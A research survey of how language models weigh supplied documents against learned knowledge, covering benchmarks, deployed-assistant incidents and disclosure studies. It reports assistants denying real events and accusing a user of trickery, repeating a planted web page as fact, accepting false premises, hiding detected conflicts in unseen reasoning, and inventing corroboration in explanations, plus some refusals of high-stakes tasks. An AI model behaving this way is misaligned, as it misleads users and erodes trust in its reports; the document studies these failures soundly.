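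Faithfulness-QA, the newest of these resources, returns to the earlier aim of training models to follow the context. Ju and colleagues released it in April 2026 and set aside 79,275 of its items for training. In one item, "Kiyomori" replaces Saint Bernadette Soubirous as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes in 1858, and the model has to answer "Kiyomori". The paper reports no training results, so it is still unknown whether the dataset helps. Each item also keeps the original passage, so a researcher could measure any loss of accuracy on true text.

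### Following the context more is not better judgement

Suppose a test contains 100 false passages that contradict a model's correct stored answers and 100 true passages that contradict its wrong ones. The model follows 60 passages of each kind before training and 90 of each kind after, and otherwise gives its stored answer. Its context-following rate rises from 60% to 90%, but it still answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly (40 + 60 before training, 10 + 90 after). Training has not made it any better at distinguishing true passages from false ones.

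The terms in these papers can be misleading. Neeman and colleagues use "robustness" to mean adopting the altered answer, while the paper on Knowledgeable-R1 uses it to mean resisting misleading context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training on false passages as exposing the model to cases in which its stored knowledge is incorrect. But when researchers create a false passage by altering a true one, the model's stored answer is usually right, and the training only treats it as incorrect.

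Training a model to follow its context can also help on only some tests or make the model worse at other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues added substituted passages to Alpaca, equal to 10% of the original data, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on Memo Trap. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with context store less knowledge and depend more on the prompt. Such a model might follow a passage more often partly because it has less stored knowledge that conflicts with the passage.

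Kim and colleagues came closer to teaching models judgement. After the models' main training, the team trained them further on passages about 1,000 people. Adding errors to the passages made a model keep its stored answers more often, especially when it was confident, while removing errors made it follow the passage more often. They suggest adding errors when training systems that search the open web and removing them when training systems that use curated legal or medical collections.

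The errors in the training passages were random, so nothing in a passage showed whether it was wrong. The model could learn only how reliable passages were on average and compare that with its own confidence. A model trained this way would resist a genuine update to a well-known fact as firmly as it would resist a hoax. To teach it the difference, the training data would need errors that correlate with something in the input, such as the source. The test would need sources that were not in the training data, and true corrections as well as false claims.

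## Conflicts in real documents and in deployed assistants

Most conflict experiments use a false passage that researchers produced to contradict a correct answer the model has learned. In ordinary use, the model's answer is often the one that is wrong or out of date, and a search retrieves a true document that nobody wrote with the model in mind.

### Correcting wrong answers with real documents

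Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested such conflicts with six public question sets in which each question comes with a document containing the answer. They first asked every question without the document and set aside those the model got right. They also dropped wrong answers that didn't contradict the document, such as answers that were merely too broad. Between 14% and 82% of the questions remained, depending on the set and the model. One was which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The model had answered malaria, but the correct answer according to the document was cholera.

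The researchers then supplied the document and asked again. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in only 0.4–3.4% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 0.1–3.3% for Mistral-7B and 0.1–6.2% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Longpre and colleagues' T5 reader had returned to its stored answer up to 75% of the time on NewsQA, one of these six sets. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice.

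That seems a little too reassuring. An answer counted as kept only if it matched the closed-book answer exactly, so a reworded version fell into the category for all other wrong answers. On average, 21% of Llama 2 7B's answers were in that category. Some of them may be reworded closed-book answers, and the rest show that the model often misread a document that contained the right answer.

The prompt printed in the paper also instructed the model to extract the answer directly from the context, which may explain part of the low figure.

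The contrast with the T5 reader also does not show that real documents are more convincing than altered ones. Kortukov and colleagues tested different kinds of stored answers as well as different documents, because they kept only questions that the model got wrong. Many of those answers were probably guesses, which almost any relevant document should overturn.

### When the document mentions the old answer

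In many of the remaining failures, the model's original wrong answer also appeared in the document. For example, one question was who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The document names Coldplay as the headline act, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model answered Beyoncé both without the document and with it. For Llama 2 7B, the original answer appeared in 32–88% of the documents that failed to correct the model, depending on the question set, but in 5–28% of all the documents. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

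To test whether the mention causes the failure, they added the old answer to the prompt after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. SearchQA uses text from a search engine, and HotpotQA has questions that require several facts.

| Question set | Old answer kept: document only | Old answer kept: mention added | Correct: document only | Correct: mention added |
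|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% | 90.3% | 77.3% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 7.6% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 11.0% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 6.6% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 7.3% | 79.6% | 72.8% |

The name had a harmful effect despite being labeled as one to disregard. It stood just before the question, and a model might copy any suitable name from there. Putting a different wrong answer in the same place would show how much of the effect depends on what the model had stored.

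The researchers also tried the reverse, blanking out the start of the old answer wherever it occurred in a document. On SearchQA, Llama 2 7B then kept its old answer 0.7% of the time instead of 2.2%, but it wasn't correct more often (60.9% instead of 61.5%). Where it no longer gave the old answer, it mostly gave another wrong one, and it seems that it couldn't read those documents properly anyway.

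Even so, the effect matters for genuine updates, because a document that reports a change usually mentions what came before. A report of Spain's victory in the 2026 World Cup final will name Argentina, both as the losing side and as the previous champions. An article about a new prime minister will name the old one. In DynamicQA, passages also shifted models least on facts that change. Xie and colleagues found that models prefer passages supporting the stored answer. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that parametric bias may explain this preference, since those passages also put the stored answer in the prompt.

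Kortukov and colleagues gave the model one relevant document that always contained the answer. A real search is less dependable.

### What a search returns

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence built from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The researchers gathered up to five pieces of evidence per claim, using the summary from the fact-checking article and the most relevant paragraphs from Google and Bing searches. Two people judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

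About half of the evidence did not clearly support either side or was insufficient to settle the claim. Synthetic datasets leave this case out because they contain only passages written to support one answer.

The researchers compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA (the fluent passages of Xie and colleagues). They asked Llama 3.1 8B, without showing it evidence, whether each claim was true or false, then compared its verdicts with the evidence. The verdicts conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The last figure fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which describes knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved data. But the figure covers only supporting evidence. Evidence that takes no side can't conflict with a verdict, so conflicts can make up at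 most about half of DRUID as a whole.

To measure how well a model used the evidence, Hagström and colleagues compared the probabilities of three replies ("True", "False" and "None") with and without the evidence. They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, counted it as positive if it was in the direction the evidence supported and negative if it wasn't, and averaged the three results. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim and raises "False" from 30% to 70%, while "True" falls from 50% to 20% and "None" from 20% to 10%. "False" has gained 40 of a possible 70 points (0.57), "True" has lost 30 of its 50 (0.60), and "None" has lost 10 of its 20 (0.50). The score is the average, 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unlike the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, it is negative if the evidence moves the model away from the reply it supports.

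On the two synthetic datasets, ConflictQA and CounterFact, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B used supporting evidence much better than refuting evidence, which often backfired. On DRUID, evidence rarely backfired, and supporting evidence had less influence than on the synthetic datasets. Hagström and colleagues suspect that these differences come from how the synthetic passages were made. In ConflictQA, Llama 2 7B wrote the claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting passages. The bare sentences in CounterFact are so unnatural that both models predicted them poorly.

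References to outside sources hardly affected how well the models used the evidence in DRUID, as Wan and colleagues had found with disputed questions. In ConflictQA, models made better use of supporting passages that shared more words with the claim, but this correlation was weak in DRUID.

No single feature predicted much. The models' answers did follow refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site, though not necessarily because of the site's reputation. Fact-checking pages discuss the exact claim and often state a verdict on it, which makes them unusually easy to use. These findings are correlations from two small models and one kind of task, but they give some reason to doubt that the attention heads researchers identified with CounterFact prompts matter as much when a model reads ordinary web pages.

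Real sources also contradict each other. *WikiContradict* (2024) presents 253 cases in which Wikipedia's editors had flagged a contradiction. Annotators isolated the conflicting passages and wrote questions that reveal the disagreement, which the language models tested often failed to identify or handle. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a human-annotated benchmark for models that answer from search results. Both benchmarks concern disagreements between sources, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the model's stored knowledge interfered.

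### Assistants that kept the old answer

Unlike an experimenter, someone who gets a wrong answer from a deployed assistant usually doesn't know what was in the prompt or what the model would have answered without any documents. The assistant may not have searched, the search may have returned the wrong pages, or the model may have had the right page and rejected it. Only in the last case did the model choose wrongly between sources, and that is a knowledge conflict only if the model had a stored answer.

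In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It replied that he was trying to trick it. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it also rejected the proofs he offered and accepted the year only after a Google search. Many outlets carried the story, but it comes from Karpathy's own post on X, so it counts as one observation.

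Search was off, so this was not a retrieval failure. The prompt contained the user's claim and his proofs, but the model answered from what it had learned. However, a model can only infer the current year from how recent its training text is, and its estimate should account for people still using it a year or more after that text ends. On that reasoning, 2025 was more likely than 2024 even before Karpathy offered any evidence.

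In a LessWrong post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user reports a related error. While editing a newsletter about recent events, the model mistook a genuine update for a supposition and decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

Search was available in the next case. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked several assistants why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. The free version of ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, replied that the premise probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The AI critic Gary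 Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

WIRED blamed the errors on old training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the researchers attribute the original error to the automatic system that decides whether a question needs a search. They couldn't observe that decision, and much more news coverage was available by then. But a Perplexity spokesperson gave WIRED a similar explanation, saying that Perplexity's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less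 computing power to it.

If CJR is right, the model had learned that Maduro was president and had seen no news report to the contrary, only the wording of the question. People do ask about invasions that never happened, so some doubt was reasonable, but a flat denial was not, especially when a search could have settled the matter. The denials also look quite different from the results of FutureBench, where models accepted nearly all false passages about events after their training. FutureBench presented the new claims in full passages rather than as assumptions in a user's question.

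### Assistants that repeated a bad page

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, made the opposite error soon after their launch in 2024. One recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and another advised eating at least one small rock a day. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalls both in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

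In these cases, search returned bad text. The model behind the summaries had very probably learned that people don't eat glue or rocks, though an outsider can't check what it would have answered without the search results. If so, these were true knowledge conflicts, and the model followed the retrieved text even though the claims were absurd. One possible reason is that summarizing search results is close to answering only from a given passage, a task in which a model may rarely use what it has learned.

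In February 2026, Germain tested how easily someone could deliberately mislead these systems. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists as competitive hot dog eaters, an invented ranking with himself first. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google repeated it as fact. He did the same with imaginary traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and the interviewer got Google to repeat that claim during the interview.

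This was probably not a knowledge conflict. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for the subject, so the models can hardly have stored an answer. Search also found the most relevant page there was. The mistake was to present one man's claim about himself as established fact, and a warning about the source would have avoided it. Germain also found companies influencing answers about medical products and personal finance in much the same way, with far more at stake.

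Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that contradicted Germain's page by claiming she had beaten him, but the assistant she tested still named him as champion. Germain guesses that more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which described it as false. That would fit the finding by Schuster and colleagues that repetition can outweigh the quality of a source. Alternatively, her page may never have reached the model.

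### From incidents to rates

An incident proves that an assistant can make a certain error, but the number of incidents is almost no evidence of how often it does. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT has 800 million users. If each of them asked one factual question a week and the assistant got one in a million wrong, it would still give 800 wrong answers a week, enough to supply journalists with examples. An error rate of 1% would produce 8 million, but news coverage might be much the same. People also share the funniest replies and rarely post correct ones.

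NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and records whether they repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer. The table shows the results for August 2024, July 2025 and August 2025. The August 2025 results come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which covers 10 chatbots, and the July results come from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covers 11. The August debunking rates are 100% minus the rates of repeating the claim and declining to answer.

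| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline finding is that the chatbots' rate of false claims nearly doubled in a year. But the chatbots also debunked more claims, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of false claims rose much less, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. The monthly figures evidently vary a lot, since a comparison ending in July instead of August would have shown hardly any rise in false claims.

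NewsGuard blames web search, which exposes chatbots to unreliable sites and to propaganda planted by state-backed groups. This is plausible, but as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them more willing to answer at about the same time. To separate the effects of these changes, an auditor would have to run the same prompts with search switched on and off. Adding web search can't easily explain the change in Perplexity, which was already a search product. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. A worse supply of web pages or a change in how Perplexity selected them could account for this.

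The scores for individual chatbots are less certain than the averages. Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 16.67%, which would match 3 and 5 answers out of 30. If NewsGuard did use 30 prompts per chatbot, Gemini's true rate on such prompts could be from about 7% to 34%, and the gap between Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard also sells data for making AI systems more reliable, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

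Even a precise score would not give the error rate in everyday use, since every prompt concerns a claim that NewsGuard already knows to be false. It would not give the rate of knowledge conflict either, because a model has no stored answer about a claim that appeared after its training ended and can only judge the pages it finds. For example, one prompt in August 2025 was about a claim, spread by a Russian influence operation, that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

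In its August 2026 briefing, NewsGuard reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time. If NewsGuard used the same counting method as before, that figure includes refusals. The cause could be bad search results, what the models learned in training, or instructions from their developers, and each would need a different remedy.

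## Tests of misinformation, correction and disclosure

Suppose a doctor pastes an article into a chat and asks an assistant to use it to update the emergency department's protocol for chest wounds. According to the article, a patient with a stab wound, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds needs a thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The correct next step is a pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to test whether models tell users when a source conflicts with what the model has learned.

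If the assistant writes "thoracentesis" into the protocol, its response is faithful to the article but could kill a patient. If it silently writes "pericardiocentesis", the response is accurate but unfaithful, and the doctor may not notice that the protocol now contradicts its source. The assistant could also follow the article and add a note that the standard treatment is different. This response would lose marks for faithfulness because the article doesn't support the note, and for accuracy because the protocol is still wrong. But the doctor most needs to see that note, so an experimenter should also measure whether a response discloses the conflict.

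### Four views of what the assistant should do

Shaier and colleagues argue that the assistant should follow the article, since facts such as medical guidelines change. A reader who finds a mistake can also trace it to the article and correct it there, but can't look up where an answer stored in the model came from. However, the article may be a hoax or simply wrong. A search component could in principle filter out bad pages, but it can't protect a doctor who supplies the article herself.

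Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, argue instead for "factual strictness", meaning that a model should stay accurate however the prompt pressures it. A user who repeats a falsehood usually doesn't know it is false, and so can't ask for a correction. But sometimes the model is wrong. One of the false premises they use concerns the advantages of Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5, neither of which exists. A strict model might just as firmly deny that a version exists if it came out after the model's training ended, as some assistants denied Maduro's capture. Strictness is easier to defend for fixed facts, such as the year a car went on sale.

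In the ethics statement of *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice of source depends on the situation. The supplied text may take precedence when facts need updating, and stored knowledge may take precedence when somebody may have tampered with the text. On matters of opinion, there may be no correct answer. The tasks that Sun and colleagues compared fit this view, since copying a sentence from a false passage is not a mistake if the user asked for a copy. However, users rarely explain which source they want the model to trust. Someone who asks for a summary of an article would probably still want to know that its main claim is false. The task can therefore determine what the summary should contain but leave open whether the model should also mention the error.

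The remaining option is to answer and disclose the conflict. Wang and colleagues want a model to point out where the sources disagree, give both answers and let the user choose. This works even when the model can't tell which source is right. But users may stop reading warnings if there are too many, and a warning may do little good if dangerous instructions follow it. Luo and colleagues therefore expect a careful model to flag conflicts more often and refuse more often when the stakes are high.

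### Arguing with a model

Early tests of misinformation examined whether a user could talk a model out of a correct answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, began with questions the model had answered correctly, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale (Jonah). The user then claimed the answer was Noah, and in up to three more messages either repeated the claim or argued for it. One argument cited invented findings about extinct whales.

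After each message, the researchers asked the original question again and left the repeated question and its answer out of the conversation history. They relied on these answers instead of the model's replies to the user, because a model may agree with a user out of sycophancy without changing its answer to the question.

ChatGPT switched to a wrong answer on 50.1% of the questions and GPT-4 on 20.7%. Appeals to logic and evidence worked best in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and appeals to the speaker's credentials worked best in the other five. The percentages are cumulative. Each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer, so a model that might have returned to the right answer still counted as misled. The tests date from autumn 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

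### False claims inside routine requests

Chen and colleagues tested a less obvious kind of pressure, in which the user doesn't argue and just wants a job done. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each contained a false premise, then reviewed the requests by hand. They gave eight models each request on its own and then in up to ten longer versions, which added details such as the user's background, a format, a length limit or an instruction to stick to the task.

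In one test, a user asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that customers first received the car in 2012. In a longer version, the user mentioned a literature review, asked for formal academic prose and told the model to write only what they had outlined. DeepSeek then described the car as debuting in 2008.

The table gives results for five of the models. The middle column is the paper's main measure, which counts only premises that the model had corrected in response to the short request. The last column comes from a separate test on all 300 premises, with a single version that combined all the additions. In both columns, complying means presenting the false premise as fact without hedging.

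| Model | Corrected the short request | Complied with at least one longer version | Complied with a single combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

On the headline measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4%, Qwen3.5-9B 46.0% and Qwen3.5-Plus 19.3%. These figures overstate how often a model complies with any one request, because a premise counts as a failure if the model complies with even one of its ten versions. A model that complied with each version 20% of the time, independently, would comply at least once for 89% of the premises. The last column is a better guide to a single request, and it still shows a large effect. With the short request, the same five models complied at most 5% of the time.

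The user's background made almost no difference. On average across six models, a length limit alone raised compliance by 8.9 percentage points, and an instruction to stick to the task raised it by 10.1. When the prompt also told the model to state the premise as fact without caveats, Gemini complied 97.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 90.0%. But a version that told the models to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise reduced these rates to 75.3% and 38.0%, perhaps because it looked like an attack and made the models more cautious.

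Someone who thinks the task should decide how a model responds could fairly say that the models did as the user asked when the prompt forbade caveats. But a user who wants a short paragraph for a literature review has only chosen a format and has not asked for a false date.

### Did the model notice the error?

To find out why models comply, Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B on 134 false premises that it had corrected in the short request but accepted in a longer one. The model encoded the false claim almost identically in both (cosine similarity above 0.99). It also gave the claim's words similar probabilities in both, with a correlation of 0.96.

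In the early layers, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in the longer request as in the short one. In the late layers, it received 2 to 2.3 times as much, but by then the internal states that led to correction had already separated from those that led to compliance.

The researchers conclude that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. The match between the two requests is weak evidence for this, because a true claim would probably match just as well. It shows only that the extra text did not change how the network encoded the words. Comparing false claims with true ones would be a better test. The early drop in attention may be partly due to length, since a longer request has more words competing for attention. The strongest evidence that the model had learned the fact is still that it corrected the short request.

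The researchers also steered the model with a direction built from the average difference between the two kinds of request. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the 134 false premises, compared with 20.5% after a written instruction to check facts. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. The correction test also included no true premises, so it didn't measure how often the steered model would wrongly object to them.

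### When a correction is not enough

In medicine, a model can correct a patient's mistake and still give harmful advice. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors advise patients. In each case, the doctor had addressed a mistaken assumption instead of answering the question as asked.

The researchers put 100 of these questions to five models. They measured how often a response addressed a false assumption and how often it accommodated one by still giving the patient the requested information. In another test, they gave the models a list of the assumptions the doctor had corrected.

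| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated it | Accommodated it despite having the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns imply that GPT-5 did both in at least 61% of its responses. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. GPT-5 warned her not to try it herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Physicians also reviewed ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

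With the list, the models addressed the assumptions in 92–100% of their responses but still accommodated many of them, so failing to spot the mistake was only part of the problem. Asking the models to identify false assumptions before answering reduced accommodation in all five, though by only one point in GPT-5. Supplying retrieved medical texts also reduced accommodation, but every model then addressed fewer of the assumptions.

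This is the best evidence that disclosure alone can be inadequate. But the measure is strict, because a response that explained how to remove the splinter counted as accommodating even if it also sent the patient to hospital. Every question also contained a mistaken assumption, so a model could have avoided accommodating any of them by refusing to answer. The results are more informative about safe advice than about knowledge conflict, because many of the mistakes are matters of clinical judgement, such as whether a lump is likely to be cancer, and the researchers didn't first check what each model had learned.

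### Finding the conflict and giving both answers

A model has to detect a conflict before it can disclose it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short passage about each of 9,083 subjects, then altered the passages by entity substitution. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether an altered passage conflicted with what it had learned, it detected only 14.4% of the conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 63.9%. In both cases the model almost never reported a conflict in an unaltered passage.

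Locating the conflict was harder. The researchers asked the model whether the passage conflicted with its knowledge on the point a particular question was about. GPT-3.5 found 47.4% of the conflicts with the prompt that best balanced missed conflicts against false alarms. Some of the failures may have been due to the test items, because only 83.5% of the items that people checked contained a perfectly clear conflict.

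The last task was to answer once from the passage and once from stored knowledge. With a plain instruction, GPT-3.5 gave both expected answers 3.1% of the time. When it failed, it had usually given just one answer. More detailed instructions raised the success rate to 56.9%. GPT-4 gave both expected answers 5.7% of the time with the plain instruction and 65.6% with its best prompt. The wording of the instruction affected the results far more than which of these two models was used.

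In all three tasks, the model was told that there might be a conflict or that there were two sources to consider, but a user who doesn't know that a document is wrong has no reason to ask about a conflict.

### Five newer models and 86 false claims

Luo and colleagues, mostly at the company Faculty AI, therefore tested whether models mention a conflict without being asked. They took MMLU-Pro questions on health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then had a language model write a text supporting a wrong answer to each question.

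Each text came in three formats: a casual three-sentence LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article with references (the "medium" format) and a formal research paper. The accompanying request had either low or high stakes. For the stab wound, the user wanted help with personal study notes in the low-stakes version and with an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes one. The models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response completed the task, flagged the conflict and corrected the claim.

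GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the false claim. It complied more often than Sonnet 5, and when it did, it corrected the claim more often than any other model. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, and when it complied, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to flag the conflict.

The two strategies may be more alike than these labels suggest. The researchers read 74 refusals from the study and found only 9 in which the model provided nothing. In some of the others, the model corrected the main error and drafted a revised text, which many users would call help. Which strategy is safer also depends on how visible the correction is. A doctor can hardly overlook a refusal but may overlook a correction in the middle of a long protocol, as in the medical responses where the warning took up a twentieth of the text.

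Luo and colleagues expected a careful model to comply less and flag conflicts more often when the stakes were higher, the subject was riskier or the document looked more authoritative. None of the five models did so consistently. Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 complied less when the stakes were high, and no model flagged conflicts much more often. Sonnet 5 also complied less as the documents became more formal, while the other models changed little.

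The expectation about stakes is reasonable, but the one about authoritative documents is debatable. A false claim does more damage in a convincing paper than in a LinkedIn post. But the model has no advance information that the claim is false, and under the odds account a credible source should make it more likely to accept a correction. It would make more sense to expect such documents to increase disclosure rather than refusals.

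The models flagged false claims much less often when the claims seemed plausible. The five models rated the medium-format articles from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true), and the researchers averaged their ratings. In high-stakes tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the claims at the bottom of the scale but only about 25% of those at the top. They therefore warned users least about the errors that users are least likely to catch. A model that rates a false article as true has probably failed to notice the conflict, even though it answered the underlying question correctly beforehand, so the missing warnings need not mean that the models were hiding anything.

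The study also included documents that supported the correct answers. With these documents, the models completed far more tasks and flagged far fewer conflicts, so they were not flagging conflicts indiscriminately. They sometimes flagged a conflict where the researchers had intended none, which could be a false alarm or a real mistake in the generated text.

### Conflicts that appear only in the reasoning

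In a separate multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues combined their medium-format articles with passages from FaithEval and from Xie and colleagues' dataset. The same five models wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. They mostly chose the passage's answer, except on FaithEval, where the claims are often absurd. They pointed out the conflict in only about a third of the justifications.

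In every model, flagging the conflict was correlated with keeping the stored answer. This doesn't show that flagging helps a model resist a false passage, because a model that rejects the passage almost has to mention it to justify its answer, while a model that accepts the passage can just repeat its argument. An experimenter could test the effect of flagging by telling the model, in a randomly chosen half of the trials, to look for a conflict.

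Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict substantially more often in their written reasoning than in the justification the user would see. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so the user would not learn of a conflict flagged only there. The justifications were short, but a contradiction of the passage's central claim should be one of the last things to leave out. Claude instead flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged a conflict to the user and then chose the false answer.

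The researchers tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation. A system prompt that asked for disclosure might have improved the results. The researchers point out that developers alone currently decide how much their models disclose, and that users have no reliable way to change this.

### Can users rely on the explanation?

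A model that explains its choice may not explain it accurately. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested eight models, counting versions with and without visible reasoning separately, on 200 PopQA questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. For the obscure subjects, each model was given the same false claim both in a conversation about a new source and in a prompt that told it to use its own knowledge.

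In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim in one setting and rejected it in the other. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the two explanations had an average similarity in meaning of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer, a comet discoverer and a guitar teacher. In one setting it then partly accepted the false claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

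The similarity measure isn't precise enough to support Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the argument in such explanations is the wrong thing to monitor. Two explanations can score as very similar because they mention the same facts, even if they draw opposite conclusions from them. The removed phrases, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", may also have been honest accounts of why the answer changed, since only one of the two prompts told the model to use its own knowledge.

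He recommends monitoring the model's confidence instead. Each model rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, confidence tended to be higher when the model had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation.

Across all conditions, Claude's confidence had almost no relation to whether it followed the false claim. The preprint attributes this to the prompt that told Claude to use its own knowledge. But data that included this prompt showed a strong correlation (−0.587) on obscure subjects. A more likely cause is a third prompt, which required an answer from the document and asked how confident the model was in it. Under this third prompt, Claude nearly always followed the false claim, as instructed.

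Some explanations also invented support for the false claim. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that there is indeed a village of that name in Nebraska, although no such village exists. A user who read such an explanation would think that two sources agreed, when the model had only the document. An automatic detector flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the responses in which Llama followed a false document, and in 3.6–6.2% for the other models. About 40% of the flags were false alarms, so Llama's true rate would be near 9%.
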